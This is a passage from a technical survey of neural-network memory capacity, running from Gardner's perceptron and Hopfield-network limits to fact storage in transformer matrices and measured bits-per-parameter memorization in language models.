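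The average volume over all 64 labelings is 1/64, and in general it is $2^{-p}$. This average never reaches zero, because the few labelings with solutions keep it positive even when most have none. Gardner therefore averaged the logarithm of the volume. As *Simplified derivations for high-dimensional convex learning problems* (2024) explains, this logarithm divided by $N$ is nearly the same for every random set of patterns when $N$ is large, so its average describes a typical case.

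Averaging a logarithm directly is hard. Gardner used the replica method, which physicists had developed for magnets with random interactions and which relies on the identity

$$\langle \ln V \rangle = \lim_{n \to 0} \frac{\langle V^n \rangle - 1}{n}$$

For a whole number $n$, $V^n$ is the volume available to $n$ copies of the perceptron that must all store the same patterns. Its average can be calculated, and the formula is then extended to $n = 0$.

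The calculation follows the overlap $q$ between two randomly chosen solutions, which is 1 if they are identical. *On the capacity of neural networks* (2022) describes how it changes with the load $\alpha = p/N$. At low load the solutions occupy a large region, and two of them usually have little in common, so $q$ is near 0. Each further pattern removes part of the region. Capacity is the load at which $q$ reaches 1 and the region has shrunk to a point. If $\varphi$ is the density of a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the capacity $\alpha_c$ at margin $\kappa$ satisfies

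$$\frac{1}{\alpha_c(\kappa)} = \int_{-\kappa}^{\infty} (\kappa + z)^2\, \varphi(z)\, dz$$

| Margin | Capacity (patterns per weight) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 0.20 |

At margin 0 the integral is 1/2, which gives Cover's capacity of 2. A positive margin reduces capacity but protects against errors in the input. If a random 10% of a pattern's binary inputs flip, the perceptron mislabels the pattern about 9% of the time when the pattern's stability before the flips was exactly 1, and nearly half the time when it was barely above 0.

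*The space of interactions in neural networks* (Mézard, 1989) derives Gardner's results without replicas, by adding one pattern and then one weight to a large system. This approach makes the capacity formula easier to interpret. Before the weights adjust to a new random pattern, its stability follows a bell curve around zero. If the stability already exceeds the margin, the weights don't have to change; otherwise they have to make up the shortfall. The integral in the formula is the average squared shortfall, and capacity is reached when the total over all patterns equals $N$. At margin 1 the average is 1.92, almost four times its value at margin 0, so the perceptron can store only about a quarter as many patterns as at margin 0.

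The replica calculation was not a proof, but mathematicians have since proved many of Gardner's findings, according to *Another look at the Gardner problem* (Stojnic, 2013). *Negative spherical perceptron* (2013) describes the capacity formula as essentially settled for nonnegative margins.

### The Hopfield network

A Hopfield network stores whole patterns of activity instead of labels. It has $N$ neurons with values of 1 or −1, and every neuron receives input from all the others. To recall a memory, we start the network from a damaged version of the pattern. Each neuron then repeatedly takes the sign of its weighted input until the activity stops changing. Storage follows a fixed rule that strengthens the connection between two neurons for each pattern in which they agree and weakens it for each pattern in which they differ:

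$$w_{ij} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\mu=1}^{p} \xi_i^{\mu}\xi_j^{\mu}$$

When the network is in one of its stored patterns, that pattern adds a signal of size 1 to each neuron's input, in the correct direction. The other patterns add random interference with a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{p/N}$. Fusi gives the limit for successful recall as $0.14N$ patterns, and the more exact figure is about $0.138N$. At this load the interference has a standard deviation of 0.37 and outweighs the signal in about 0.36% of neurons. Those neurons switch to the wrong value, which adds interference for the rest. Just below the limit, the errors stop spreading when 1% to 2% of neurons are wrong, but above it they spread until the memory is lost.

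Each pattern contains $N$ bits and the network has about $N^2$ weights, so $0.138N$ patterns amount to 0.138 bits per weight. The rule gives the connections from $i$ to $j$ and from $j$ to $i$ the same weight, and counting each pair once doubles the figure to 0.276.

Requiring recall without errors lowers the capacity and changes how it grows with the size of the network. According to *The capacity of the Hopfield associative memory* (1987), a network of $n$ neurons can store up to $n/(2\ln n)$ patterns if most of them must be recalled exactly, and up to $n/(4\ln n)$ if all of them must be. For 10,000 neurons, these limits are about 540 and 270 patterns, compared with 1,380 when a few wrong neurons are acceptable.

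### Why a fixed rule stores less than the best weights

Each neuron in a Hopfield network is a perceptron with about $N$ weights. If we could choose these weights freely, the network could hold $2N$ random patterns, or 2 bits per weight, which is 14 times as much as with the fixed rule. Part of this difference arises because the $2N$ figure only requires that the network stay in a pattern once it is there. At $2N$ patterns there is no margin, so a small error in the starting state can prevent recall. Mézard notes that patterns with larger stabilities can be recalled from more heavily damaged versions.

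We can compare both kinds of weights at the same load, $0.138N$ patterns. Under the fixed rule, a neuron's stabilities for the stored patterns follow a bell curve with a mean of 2.7 and a standard deviation of 1, and a few are negative. Gardner's formula shows that other weights would give every pattern a stability of at least 2.5. The fixed rule has a slightly higher average, but it leaves some patterns unstable and makes others more stable than necessary.

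This unevenness arises because the fixed rule adds every pattern with the same strength, regardless of whether the output is correct. The perceptron's learning rule changes the weights only for patterns whose output is wrong. Weights that get every label right typically exist up to a load of two patterns per weight, but at that load the fixed rule would get about 24% of the labels wrong.

Mézard points out that, for a perceptron with continuous weights, the set of solutions is convex (the straight line between any two solutions contains only solutions) and good algorithms reach the theoretical limit. But learning slows near the limit. The standard convergence proof for the perceptron rule guarantees success within $N/\kappa^2$ corrections, where $\kappa$ is the largest margin available. This bound is about $4.5N$ corrections at one pattern per weight and about $960N$ at 1.9 patterns per weight.

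Weights restricted to 1 and −1 are much harder to analyze and to find. Their capacity cannot exceed one pattern per weight, because $N$ weights have only $2^N$ settings, and each setting produces one labeling of the patterns. In 1989 Mézard described the exact value as unknown, but the accepted figure is now about 0.83 patterns per weight.

### Limited precision and continual overwriting

The weights in a Hopfield network can grow without limit as memories accumulate. Biological synapses, the connections between neurons, have a limited range of strengths, and Fusi cites an estimate that no more than 26 are distinguishable. He measures how well a memory survives by the overlap between the synaptic changes made when it was stored and the current strengths. This overlap is the signal, and its variation due to other memories is the noise. The measure assumes an observer who can read every synapse,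 so it gives an upper bound on what a real circuit could recall.

If synaptic weights can grow without limit, new memories leave the signal of an old one unchanged and only add noise. The signal-to-noise ratio after $t$ further memories is proportional to $\sqrt{N/t}$, where $N$ is now the number of independent synapses. If each synapse has only two possible strengths, a new memory can erase an old one. When each synapse changes with probability $q$ as a memory is stored, the ratio is initially proportional to $q\sqrt{N}$ and is multiplied by $1-q$ with each new memory.

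For a million synapses, setting the unspecified constants to 1 gives the following:

| Synapses | Initial signal-to-noise ratio | New memories until it falls to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited strengths | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Two strengths, $q = 0.5$ | 500 | 9 |
| Two strengths, $q = 0.01$ | 10 | 230 |
| Two strengths, $q = 0.0027$ | 2.7 | 370 |

Fast synapses form stronger memories than slow synapses do, but those memories disappear sooner. The number of memories grows only as $\log N$ for fast synapses and as $\sqrt{N}$ for the slowest useful ones. Allowing $m$ steps between the minimum and maximum synaptic strengths increases capacity by a factor of at most $m^2$, but for fast synapses capacity still grows only logarithmically.

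Most of this loss comes from storing each memory once, as it arrives, without being able to return to earlier ones. Low precision alone does not explain it, because a perceptron with two-valued weights could store about 0.83 patterns per weight if it could use all the patterns at once to set its weights.

Fusi's solution is to give each synapse more internal states. In the bidirectional cascade model, which he developed with Marcus Benna, a synapse has a chain of hidden variables that change at increasingly slow rates. A change in strength gradually passes down the chain, and the slow variables later pull the strength back towards its earlier value. This restores a memory lifetime proportional to $N$, and the number of hidden variables needs to grow only as $\log N$.

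### Sparse and correlated patterns

The number of storable patterns also depends on how much information each contains. In a sparse pattern, only a small fraction $f$ of the neurons is active. If storage changes only synapses between active neurons, a pattern with $f = 0.1$ changes 1% of all synapses, and memories interfere less. Treves and Rolls (1991) identify sparseness as the crucial parameter for the number of retrievable patterns per synapse. According to Fusi, the number of storable patterns can grow almost with the square of the number of neurons $N$ when $f$ is about $1/N$.

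A network can store more patterns when they are sparser, but it does not store more bits, because each pattern contains less information. A pattern over 1,000 neurons contains 1,000 bits if half are active on average, but only 81 bits if 1% are active. Under good learning rules, the total information stored stays at around one bit per synapse or below, however sparse the patterns are.

Correlation between patterns can raise the best possible capacity while lowering the capacity of a fixed rule. Gardner (1987) calculated the best possible capacity for patterns whose neurons have an average value of $m$ instead of 0, which gives any two patterns a correlation of $m^2$. She found that capacity increases with this correlation. Under the Hopfield rule, the same bias adds up across the $p$ stored patterns and pushes every neuron towards the more common value with a total strength of about $pm^3$.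 With $m = 0.2$, where 60% of neurons have the value 1, this push equals the signal at 125 patterns, and neurons can no longer hold the rarer value, no matter how large the network is.

Fusi argues that the brain probably avoids this problem by recoding experiences. Most new experiences resemble old ones, so storing only what is new about them, as a sparse pattern, is more efficient. Random patterns are then a reasonable model of what remains after recoding, even though the original experiences are far from random.

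### Applying the limits to trained networks

A language model's training data have structure, so the number of examples a network fits is a poor measure of how much it has stored. If one linear boundary determined all the labels, a perceptron could fit any number of patterns by finding that boundary. Capacity limits only how much the network can store of the data it cannot derive from a rule.

Cover's report also shows how weakly stored random labels constrain the classification of new patterns. He calls a new pattern ambiguous if boundaries that fit the training labels can put it in either class. In a large perceptron, nearly every new pattern is ambiguous up to two training patterns per weight. Beyond that, if the training labels are still separable, the ambiguous share is $1/(\alpha-1)$, where $\alpha$ is the number of training patterns per weight. Half of new patterns are ambiguous at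 $\alpha=3$ and a tenth at $\alpha=11$. Below capacity, generalization therefore depends on which solution the learning rule selects as well as on the training labels.

Gradient descent lies between Gardner's optimum and Hopfield's rule. It responds to errors, as the perceptron rule does, so Hopfield's 0.138 bits per weight is not a sensible prediction for a trained network. But the solutions of a network with several layers do not generally form a convex set, and training is not generally guaranteed to find the best one. *Memory Capacity of Neural Networks with Threshold and Rectified Linear Unit Activations* (Vershynin, 2020) cites extensive evidence that networks with more connections than training examples can often memorize all of them. This is consistent with the perceptron result that capacity grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights, but it does not show that the perceptron's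 factor of 2 applies to other networks. Researchers have to calculate or measure that factor separately for a transformer's matrices, and the amount a trained model has stored is only a lower bound on what its weights could store.

The figure of 2 bits per weight also depends on requiring the perceptron to reproduce every label in nearly any random labeling. At four patterns per weight, the perceptron fails on almost all labelings but can still reproduce about $2^{3.2N}$ of them. Choosing the weights can select any one of these, which amounts to 3.2 bits per weight. The estimate of 3.6 bits per parameter for language models therefore does not violate a general limit.

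Information can also be present in the weights without being recalled. In free recall, people see a list of words and then name as many as they can in any order. Fusi describes a model in which each recalled word leads to the one with the most similar representation, until the search starts to repeat. The model predicts $\sqrt{3\pi p/2}$ recalled words from a list of $p$, or about 22 out of 100, although people recognize many more when asked about them one at a time. A test that relies on free recall would therefore underestimate how much was stored.

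A network can forget even when its memory is not full. Fusi gives the example of a network that learns to recognize handwritten digits. When trained on the digits in random order, it reaches an accuracy close to 100%, so it has enough capacity for all ten. But when trained on only 0s and 1s, then only 2s and 3s, and so on, it ends up recognizing 8s and 9s and performs near chance on the rest. Mixing some old examples into later sessions largely prevents this loss.

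Newer versions of the Hopfield network have much larger capacities, but these do not transfer to a transformer's weights. *Forget BIT, It is All about TOKEN* (Bai, 2025) reviews versions that store a number of patterns exponential in the number of neurons, and takes a generalized Gardner capacity to show that transformers can store exponentially much knowledge. However, the formula for recall in these networks contains every stored pattern, so the memory it needs grows with the number of patterns, and the bits per stored number do not grow exponentially. One such network has the same update rule as attention, where the stored patterns are the vectors that a head attends to. In a language model those vectors come from the prompt, so this capacity is the number of items a head can tell apart in its context, not the number of facts that training can store in its weights.

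## How many associations a transformer's weight matrices can hold

A perceptron has two possible outputs, whereas a language model that completes "The capital of France is" selects one token from tens of thousands. Capacity analysis of a transformer therefore needs a memory model with many possible outputs. The simplest is a linear associative memory, a single weight matrix $W$ that maps each input vector to its paired output vector.

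### One matrix as a lookup table

Suppose there are $p$ inputs with vectors $e_1, \dots, e_p$ and $p$ outputs with vectors $u_1, \dots, u_p$, each with $d$ coordinates. For input $\mu$, the matrix gives every output $\rho$ the score $u_\rho^{\top} W e_\mu$. It has stored the association if the correct output scores highest:

$$u_\mu^{\top} W e_\mu > u_\rho^{\top} W e_\mu \quad \text{for every } \rho \ne \mu$$

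Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard (2026), in *Factual recall in linear associative memories*, calculate how many associations the best possible matrix can store when all the vectors are random. They measure the load as

$$\alpha = \frac{p \ln p}{d^2}$$

For large $d$, some matrix stores every association if the load is below 1/2, and no matrix does if it is above 1/2. With $d = 1{,}000$, the threshold is about 46,500 associations in a million weights. Picking one output out of 46,500 takes 15.5 bits, so the capacity is 0.72 bits per weight, and this figure is the same for every $d$. Counting only one-to-one pairings lowers it to 0.65 at this size, since each output already used leaves fewer choices for the remaining inputs.

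The logarithm arises because each correct output must score higher than all the others. For a matrix chosen independently of the data, this happens with probability $1/p$ for each association. If the associations were independent, all $p$ would hold with probability $p^{-p} = e^{-p \ln p}$. The matrix has $d^2$ adjustable weights to offset this small probability, so capacity depends on how $p \ln p$ compares with $d^2$.

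### The decoupled model

The associations are not independent, because all inputs share the same outputs. Giorlandino and colleagues therefore introduce a decoupled model, in which each input has its own fresh set of $p$ random outputs. This makes Gardner's method usable. As with the perceptron, they follow the overlap $q$ between two typical solutions and express the logarithm of the solution volume as a minimum over $q$. Near $q = 1$, the expression behaves like

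$$\frac{1/2 - \alpha}{1 - q}$$

If $\alpha$ is below 1/2, this rises without limit as $q$ approaches 1, so the minimum lies at a smaller overlap and many different solutions exist. If $\alpha$ is above 1/2, it falls without limit and the volume is zero.

Mathematicians have proved most of the thresholds. Barnfield, Kim and colleagues (2026) proved the value 1/2 for the original model in *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory*. Giorlandino and colleagues proved the same value for the decoupled model and extended the result to matrices of limited rank. They report that an AI model, Claude Opus 5.5, generated the first version of this proof, which they then checked. For limited rank in the original model, they proved that storage is possible below the threshold, but nobody has proved that it is impossible above it. Their predictions for the spectrum and the scores come from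 the replica method, so these are supported by simulation rather than proof.

### Why the threshold determines the spectrum

The limited-rank proof rests on an inequality that connects capacity to singular values. Scale all vectors to a length of about 1 and add up the outer products of the pairs:

$$C = \sum_{\mu=1}^{p} u_\mu e_\mu^{\top}$$

The correct scores add up to the sum of the products of matching entries of $W$ and $C$. This sum is largest when the two matrices have the same singular vectors, and it then equals $\sum_r \sigma_r(W)\,\sigma_r(C)$. A wrong output's score is random, with a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{\sum_r \sigma_r(W)^2}\,/d$, and the largest of $p$ such scores is about $\sqrt{2 \ln p}$ standard deviations above zero. If every correct score beats its largest competitor, then the average correct score beats the average largest competitor:

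$$\frac{1}{p}\sum_r \sigma_r(W)\,\sigma_r(C) \;\ge\; \frac{\sqrt{2 \ln p}}{d}\,\sqrt{\sum_r \sigma_r(W)^2}$$

For a matrix $W$ of given size, the left side is largest when its singular values are proportional to those of $C$. The squared singular values of $C$ add up to about $p$, so the best case of the inequality is $d^2 \ge 2p \ln p$, which is the threshold of 1/2. A matrix that stores the maximum must therefore have the same spectrum as $C$, up to scale. Because $C$ is a sum of many unrelated pieces, its singular values follow the Marchenko-Pastur law, which for a square matrix is a quarter-circle,

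$$\rho(\sigma) = \frac{1}{\pi}\sqrt{4 - \sigma^2}, \qquad 0 \le \sigma \le 2$$

when scaled so that the largest is 2. A full memory thus has the same spectrum as a matrix of random numbers that has stored nothing. Its effective rank, participation ratio and stable rank are all at their random baselines, and the stored information is in how the left and right singular vectors pair up.

The result changes if $W$ is a product of two thinner matrices and has rank $\kappa d$. The best choice is then to keep the largest singular values of $C$ and set the rest to zero. The threshold becomes

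$$\alpha_c(\kappa) = \frac{1}{2}\int_{x_\kappa}^{2} \sigma^2 \rho(\sigma)\, d\sigma$$

where $x_\kappa$ is the value that a share $\kappa$ of the quarter-circle exceeds. Working out the formulas gives the following values, where "before training" means a product of two random matrices for the limited ranks and one random matrix for full rank:

| Rank as a share of $d$ | Threshold load | Smallest nonzero singular value relative to largest (before training → at threshold) | Stable rank as a share of rank (before training → at threshold) |
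|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 0.31 | 0.21 → 0.63 | 0.32 → 0.62 |
| 1/2 | 0.45 | 0.08 → 0.40 | 0.23 → 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 → 0 | 0.25 → 0.25 |

Giorlandino and colleagues report 0.46 for half rank, although their formula gives 0.45. Halving the rank reduces the load by only about a tenth because the discarded singular values are small.

Filling a factored matrix with unrelated facts therefore makes its spectrum more even and raises its stable rank. In simulations at several sizes, the singular values of trained matrices closely matched the prediction in both the original and the decoupled model. In the regression model of Mainali and Teixeira, however, the effective rank falls as the network learns its first mode. A change in effective rank could come from storing facts or from learning a rule, so its direction may help tell the two apart.

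This spectrum applies only to vectors with equal variance in all directions. Giorlandino and colleagues show that unequal variances leave the threshold unchanged for Gaussian vectors because the weights can compensate, but this compensation changes the spectrum. If inputs have 1/100 of the usual variance along one direction, the matrix has to amplify that direction 10 times as much. This can produce an outlier in the spectrum even though that direction stores no more than any other.

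The prediction also ends at the threshold. Beyond it no matrix stores everything, so the spectrum depends on which errors the training loss tolerates.

### How the best matrix avoids errors

The matrix $C$ is itself a memory, built with the same kind of fixed rule as the Hopfield network. At $d = 1{,}000$ and 46,500 associations, its correct scores have a mean of 4.6 and a standard deviation of 1, measured in standard deviations of the wrong scores. The largest wrong score is typically about 4.2 in the same units, so the spread in the correct scores leads to a wrong answer for about a third of the inputs.

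The fixed rule needs a much lower load to avoid all errors. In the most likely failure, the correct score falls to half its average and a wrong score rises to the same level. With about $p^2$ pairs of correct and wrong scores, this stops happening only below a load of 1/8, which is about 13,200 associations, or 0.18 bits per weight.

The best matrix reduces the variation between correct scores. Giorlandino and colleagues trained matrices with $d = 150$ at loads of 0.2, 0.5 and 1.2. The wrong scores followed the same bell curve at every load. Below capacity, the correct scores clustered in a narrow band just above the largest wrong score, and this band widened considerably once the load exceeded capacity. Training stored the associations by raising the correct scores only as far as needed, without lowering the wrong ones.

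Barnfield and colleagues use the same idea in their proof. They store all the associations with the fixed rule on most of the coordinates, find the inputs whose correct score is too low, and add corrections for them on a small reserved block. The reserved share is $(\ln p)^{-1/8}$, which goes to zero, but so slowly that it would still be 74% for 46,500 associations. The construction therefore proves what is possible in the limit but would not work as a practical design.

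For the same reason, the threshold of 1/2 is a poor estimate at realistic sizes. Barnfield and colleagues conjecture a more precise formula:

$$d^2 \approx p\,(2 \ln p - 3 \ln \ln p)$$

For $d = 1{,}000$ this gives about 66,700 associations, or 1.07 bits per weight, if we ignore the smaller terms that the conjecture leaves open. Even with a trillion associations, the load at the threshold would still be 0.61. Simulations are consistent with this. Their simulations, across seven dimensions, gave a factor of −2.97 in front of $\ln \ln p$. Giorlandino and colleagues tested the original model up to $d = 512$ and the decoupled model up to 128. Their thresholds for the original model extrapolate to 0.50 ± 0.01.

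### Settling for a shortlist

A layer in the middle of a transformer may not need to identify the right answer, since later layers can choose among a few candidates. Barnfield and colleagues therefore analyze a softer criterion, in which the correct score only has to exceed the average of the top share $r$ of wrong scores. This guarantees that the correct output ranks within the top share $r$. Capacity then grows in proportion to $d^2$, without the logarithm:

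$$\frac{p}{d^2} = \frac{1}{(1+\kappa_r^2)\,\Phi(\kappa_r) + \kappa_r\,\varphi(\kappa_r)}$$

Here $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and $\kappa_r$ is the mean of its top fraction $r$. The right side equals Gardner's capacity at margin $\kappa_r$. Each association acts like a perceptron pattern that must exceed the average of its strongest competitors.

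| Criterion | Associations at $d = 1{,}000$ | Bits per weight |
|---|---|---|
| Correct output first | 46,500 | 0.72 |
| Within the top 1% | 123,000 | 0.82 |
| Within the top 10% | 246,000 | 0.82 |
| Within the top half | 658,000 | 0.66 |

The bit count includes only the guaranteed narrowing of the candidates, which is $\log_2(1/r)$ per association for the shortlists. The number of items rises but the total information hardly changes, as with sparse patterns in a Hopfield network. The softer of the two kinds of threshold also allows a vanishing share of the inputs to fail.

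### Whether evening out the updates raises storage

The Muon optimizer evens out the singular values of its updates, which could help or hurt storage. Barnfield and colleagues cite work by Juno Kim and others that compares how much different optimizers can store on this memory task. The inequality above gives part of the answer. When all associations matter equally and all singular values of $W$ are equal, the average correct score is 15% lower than with the best spectrum of the same total size, which is a quarter-circle. The threshold drops from 0.50 to 0.36, or from about 46,500 associations to 34,500 at $d = 1{,}000$.

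Unequal frequencies reverse this. Suppose the training data contain 100 common facts and 10,000 rare ones, and each common fact appears 100 times as often as each rare one. An ordinary gradient step from zero weights stores each fact in proportion to its frequency. With $d = 1{,}000$, interference from the common facts is then about as large as a rare fact's correct score. Recalling a rare fact would require a correct score of more than 4 standard deviations of the interference, so the matrix recalls almost none of them.

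The common facts account for about 100 very large singular values in that update. If an optimizer makes all singular values equal, the average correct score of the rare facts is, by a rough calculation, about 7 standard deviations, so the matrix recalls most of them. Equalizing the singular values can therefore increase storage when frequencies differ widely, as they do in text, even though it lowers the limit for equally frequent facts. The calculation covers only one step, and an ordinary optimizer can also learn the rare facts over many steps.

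### Several attention heads

The limited-rank formula applies to the OV matrix of an attention head. With 512-dimensional token vectors and a 64-dimensional head, the rank is one eighth of $d$. The threshold load is then 0.19, or about 5,700 associations.

If eight such heads all attend to the same token, their outputs add up and they act as one 512 × 512 matrix. Their limit is then about 13,750 associations, only 2.4 times that of one head. Heads that attend to different tokens avoid this limit because each has its own input, but adding their scores restricts what they can store.

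For example, suppose Anna was born in Rome and works in Oslo, while Ben was born in Oslo and works in Rome. One head reads the name and another reads whether the question concerns birth or work. Let $a$ and $b$ be the advantages that the names Anna and Ben give Rome over Oslo, and $x$ and $y$ those from "born" and "works". The four facts require

$$a + x > 0, \quad b + y > 0, \quad a + y < 0, \quad b + x < 0$$

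The first two inequalities make $a + b + x + y$ positive and the last two make it negative, so no weights satisfy all four. A perceptron fails for the same reason when opposite corners of a square have the same label and adjacent corners have different labels. Barnfield and colleagues prove their impossibility result similarly, by finding a weighted sum of the requirements that is a contradiction.

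Attention layers may still have large capacity on other tasks. According to Barnfield and colleagues, Nichani and others showed that a one-layer transformer can solve a factual recall task with a capacity proportional to its number of parameters, up to logarithmic factors. In that task, a single token acts as the key.

### Feed-forward layers

A feed-forward layer can store Anna's and Ben's facts because it can multiply features of its input. Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, construct such a layer directly from a list of facts, without training. It has the form

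$$f(x) = B\,\big(Ax \odot Gx\big)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the two vectors coordinate by coordinate. $A$ and $G$ are random, and $B$ adds up one outer product per fact, as $C$ does, but uses $Ak_i \odot Gk_i$ in place of the input vector $k_i$. The layer then returns a sum of the stored output vectors $v_i$, each with a weight of about $(k_i \cdot x)^2$.

The square prevents a tie between Rome and Oslo. Each question is the sum of a vector for the name and a vector for "born" or "works", and these name and "born"/"works" vectors are all perpendicular and of length 1. For Anna's birthplace, the stored question that matches in both parts has weight 4, the two that match in one part have weight 1 each, and the one that matches in neither has weight 0. Rome gets 4 + 0 and Oslo gets 1 + 1, so Rome wins. Without the square, the weights would be 2, 1, 1 and 0, and each city would get 2.

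With $F$ facts, $m$ hidden units and random vectors, Garcia and colleagues show that the smallest lead of a correct output over a wrong one is at least

$$1 - C\sqrt{\frac{F \log F}{md}}$$

where $C$ is now a constant. Capacity therefore grows with $md$ instead of $d^2$, so widening the layer adds storage even if the token vectors stay the same size. In terms of the total number of weights $n$, the layer stores on the order of $n/\log n$ facts. No design can grow faster if each weight holds a fixed number of bits, since naming one of $F$ outputs for each of $F$ inputs takes about $F \log_2 F$ bits. The formula gives a rate of growth, however, and no exact threshold like the 1/2 for a linear memory.

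To store the same number of facts, an earlier construction needed 10 to 104 times as many parameters as the most efficient variant, which adapts its features to the data. Garcia and colleagues also found a gap in capacity between their layers and trained ones, and it persisted when the vectors were unevenly distributed. The construction is therefore evidence of what such layers can do, but trained layers may use another method.

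They also prove that any feed-forward layer equals a memory of this kind after a correction for correlations between its hidden features. This is weaker evidence about trained networks than it may seem, because the proof also holds for a layer with random weights that has stored no facts. It assumes only that the output is a linear function of the hidden features and that the stored examples cover all feature directions.

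A feed-forward layer inside a transformer must recall facts from inexact inputs, because attention mixes in some information from other tokens. Garcia and colleagues tested this with sequences that contained one key among irrelevant tokens. They trained an attention layer, froze it, and inserted separately trained feed-forward layers of different widths. The feed-forward layers could recall every fact from clean inputs at a smaller width than the whole transformer required, because the transformer needed the correct outputs to lead by a clear margin. The interference term shrinks as $1/\sqrt{m}$, where $m$ is the width, so halving it takes four times the width.

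Similar outputs reduce the lead further. If the vectors for two cities have length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.9, the signal that separates them is 0.1, compared with 1 for perpendicular vectors. Garcia and colleagues extend their bound to such cases with four factors that describe how clustered the inputs and outputs are and how the two clusterings align. The extended bound tracked the measured leads with an $R^2$ of at least 0.95. Unequal variances alone did not lower the limit for the best linear memory, but this construction cannot compensate for them in the same way because its features are random and its rule is fixed.

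### Storage that training can reach

Training may need a lot of data to find weights that store every fact, even when such weights exist. *Learning to Recall with Transformers Beyond Orthogonal Embeddings* (Vural, Bietti and colleagues, 2026) studies a one-layer transformer that has to find one marked token in a sequence of $L$ random tokens and give its label. For a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, each with its own label, storing the labels requires roughly $d^2 \ge V$ for attention alone and $md \ge V$ with a feed-forward layer, up to logarithmic factors. The model also needs at least about $V \ln V$ training sequences to see every token in the marked position.

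If the token vectors were perpendicular, $d$ would have to be at least $V$. Random vectors allow a much smaller $d$, but their overlaps add noise to the gradient. Vural and colleagues calculate the effect for three gradient steps, with the first matrix of the feed-forward layer fixed at random values. Training succeeds when the signal in the gradient exceeds several sources of noise. The random feed-forward weights contribute one of them, which requires

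$$N d \sqrt{m} \;\gtrsim\; V L^2$$

where $N$ is the number of training sequences. Where this condition is the strictest, doubling the sequence length takes four times as many training sequences, or vectors with four times as many dimensions. For short sequences, the model can reach the best possible storage with close to the minimum amount of data. For long ones, it has to give up one or the other.

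Real training uses far more than three steps, but Vural and colleagues saw similar scaling when they trained the model until its loss was low. They also prove a lower bound for any method that learns about the data only through gradients at the starting weights. A trained transformer can therefore store fewer associations than its matrices have room for, because the relevant token is hard to find.

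## Counting the bits stored in trained language models

Theory gives upper bounds on what a transformer's matrices can store, but training may not reach them, so researchers also measure how much trained models store. The usual method treats a language model as a compression program. A token that the model assigns probability $p$ takes $-\log_2 p$ bits to encode, so text that the model predicts well has a short code. If training on a passage shortens its code by 600 bits, and only memorization can explain the reduction, then the weights store 600 bits of information about that passage.

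### Memorizing random tokens

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, ruled out other explanations by training on random data. They drew sequences of 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, with every token equally likely. Each token then carries $\log_2 2048 = 11$ bits, a sequence carries 704 bits, and no rule can predict the next token. A model that has learned nothing gives every token a probability of 1/2,048 and needs all 704 bits. If training raises the probability of each correct token to 1/2, the code shrinks to 64 bits, so the model holds 640 bits about the sequence. For $N$ sequences $x_1, \dots, x_N$ with code lengths $\ell(x_i)$, the total is

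$$\text{memorized bits} = 704\,N - \sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell(x_i)$$

Morris and colleagues trained each model on data sets of increasing size. The total number of bits stored grows with the data until the model has no room for more, then levels off. They took the highest total as the model's capacity and divided it by the number of parameters.

Their models used the architecture of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, with one to eight layers and roughly 100,000 to 20 million parameters. They trained each model for a million steps on batches of 2,048 sequences, using bfloat16, a 16-bit number format. They repeated each combination of model and data set with five random seeds. The capacities were about 3.6 bits per parameter.

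One of the models has 6.86 million parameters and a capacity of 23.9 million bits, or 3.5 bits per parameter. That is enough for about 34,000 sequences of 704 bits each. The true number is slightly higher, because even a model that had memorized all 34,000 perfectly would need 15 of the 704 bits to identify which one comes next. The 2025 version of the paper labels this capacity "23.9 MB", which normally means megabytes. That would be 191 million bits, or 28 per parameter, more than a 16-bit weight can hold. The unit must therefore be megabits, and the model stores about 3 megabytes.

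A model can reach its capacity without memorizing any sequence in full, because the total also counts small improvements in prediction. A model with a capacity of 3.6 million bits could store 5,000 complete sequences or an average of 3.6 bits about each of a million sequences.

The capacity estimate depends little on the size of the data set once the model is full. Morris and colleagues report that one model stored between 3.56 and 3.65 million bits across a wide range of data set sizes, starting at 16,000 sequences. With 8 million sequences, the total was only 1.98 million bits. Each sequence appeared only about 256 times in that run, compared with about 60,000 times in the run with 34,000 sequences, and they expect longer training would have raised the total. They describe this model as having 8 million parameters, but the totals match their other results only if it has about 1 million.

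### Model shape and numerical precision

The figure of 3.6 is close to an average over models of different shapes. Morris and colleagues measured 16 combinations of depth and width in both 16-bit and 32-bit precision. Five of them show the range:

| Layers | Width | Parameters | Bits per parameter, 16-bit | Bits per parameter, 32-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 80,400 | 3.93 | 4.23 |
| 1 | 256 | 1,330,000 | 2.88 | 3.12 |
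| 4 | 128 | 1,060,000 | 3.53 | 3.78 |
| 8 | 32 | 169,000 | 2.86 | 3.02 |
| 8 | 256 | 6,860,000 | 3.65 | 3.96 |

Widening the one-layer model lowered its capacity per parameter, while widening the eight-layer model raised it. Capacity is therefore roughly proportional to the number of parameters, but a model's shape can change it by about a third.

Doubling the precision from 16 to 32 bits per weight raised average storage only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, or 9%, so training can use very little of the added precision to store information.

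### Memorization and generalization in ordinary text

A short code for ordinary text does not prove that a model memorized the text. Morris and colleagues give the example of a model that answers "What is 2^100?" with all 31 digits. The model may have stored the answer, or it may be able to multiply. The same problem affects extraction tests, in which researchers give a model the beginning of a passage and check whether it produces the rest.

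To separate the two, they compare the model with a reference model that stands for general knowledge of the language. Unintended memorization is the information that the model holds about a particular data set beyond what the reference already provides. In terms of mutual information, if $X$ is the data, $\Theta$ the reference and $\hat\Theta$ the trained model, it is

$$\text{mem}_U = H(X \mid \Theta) - H(X \mid \Theta, \hat\Theta)$$

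The first term is the uncertainty about the data given the reference model, and the second is the uncertainty given both models. These entropies are defined for random variables, but a researcher has one data set and one model, so Morris and colleagues replace them with code lengths. For the second term, they use whichever model gives the passage the higher probability. If a passage takes 240 bits to encode with the reference model and 180 with the trained model, the trained model has memorized 60 bits. If it takes 260 bits with the trained model, the memorized amount is zero.

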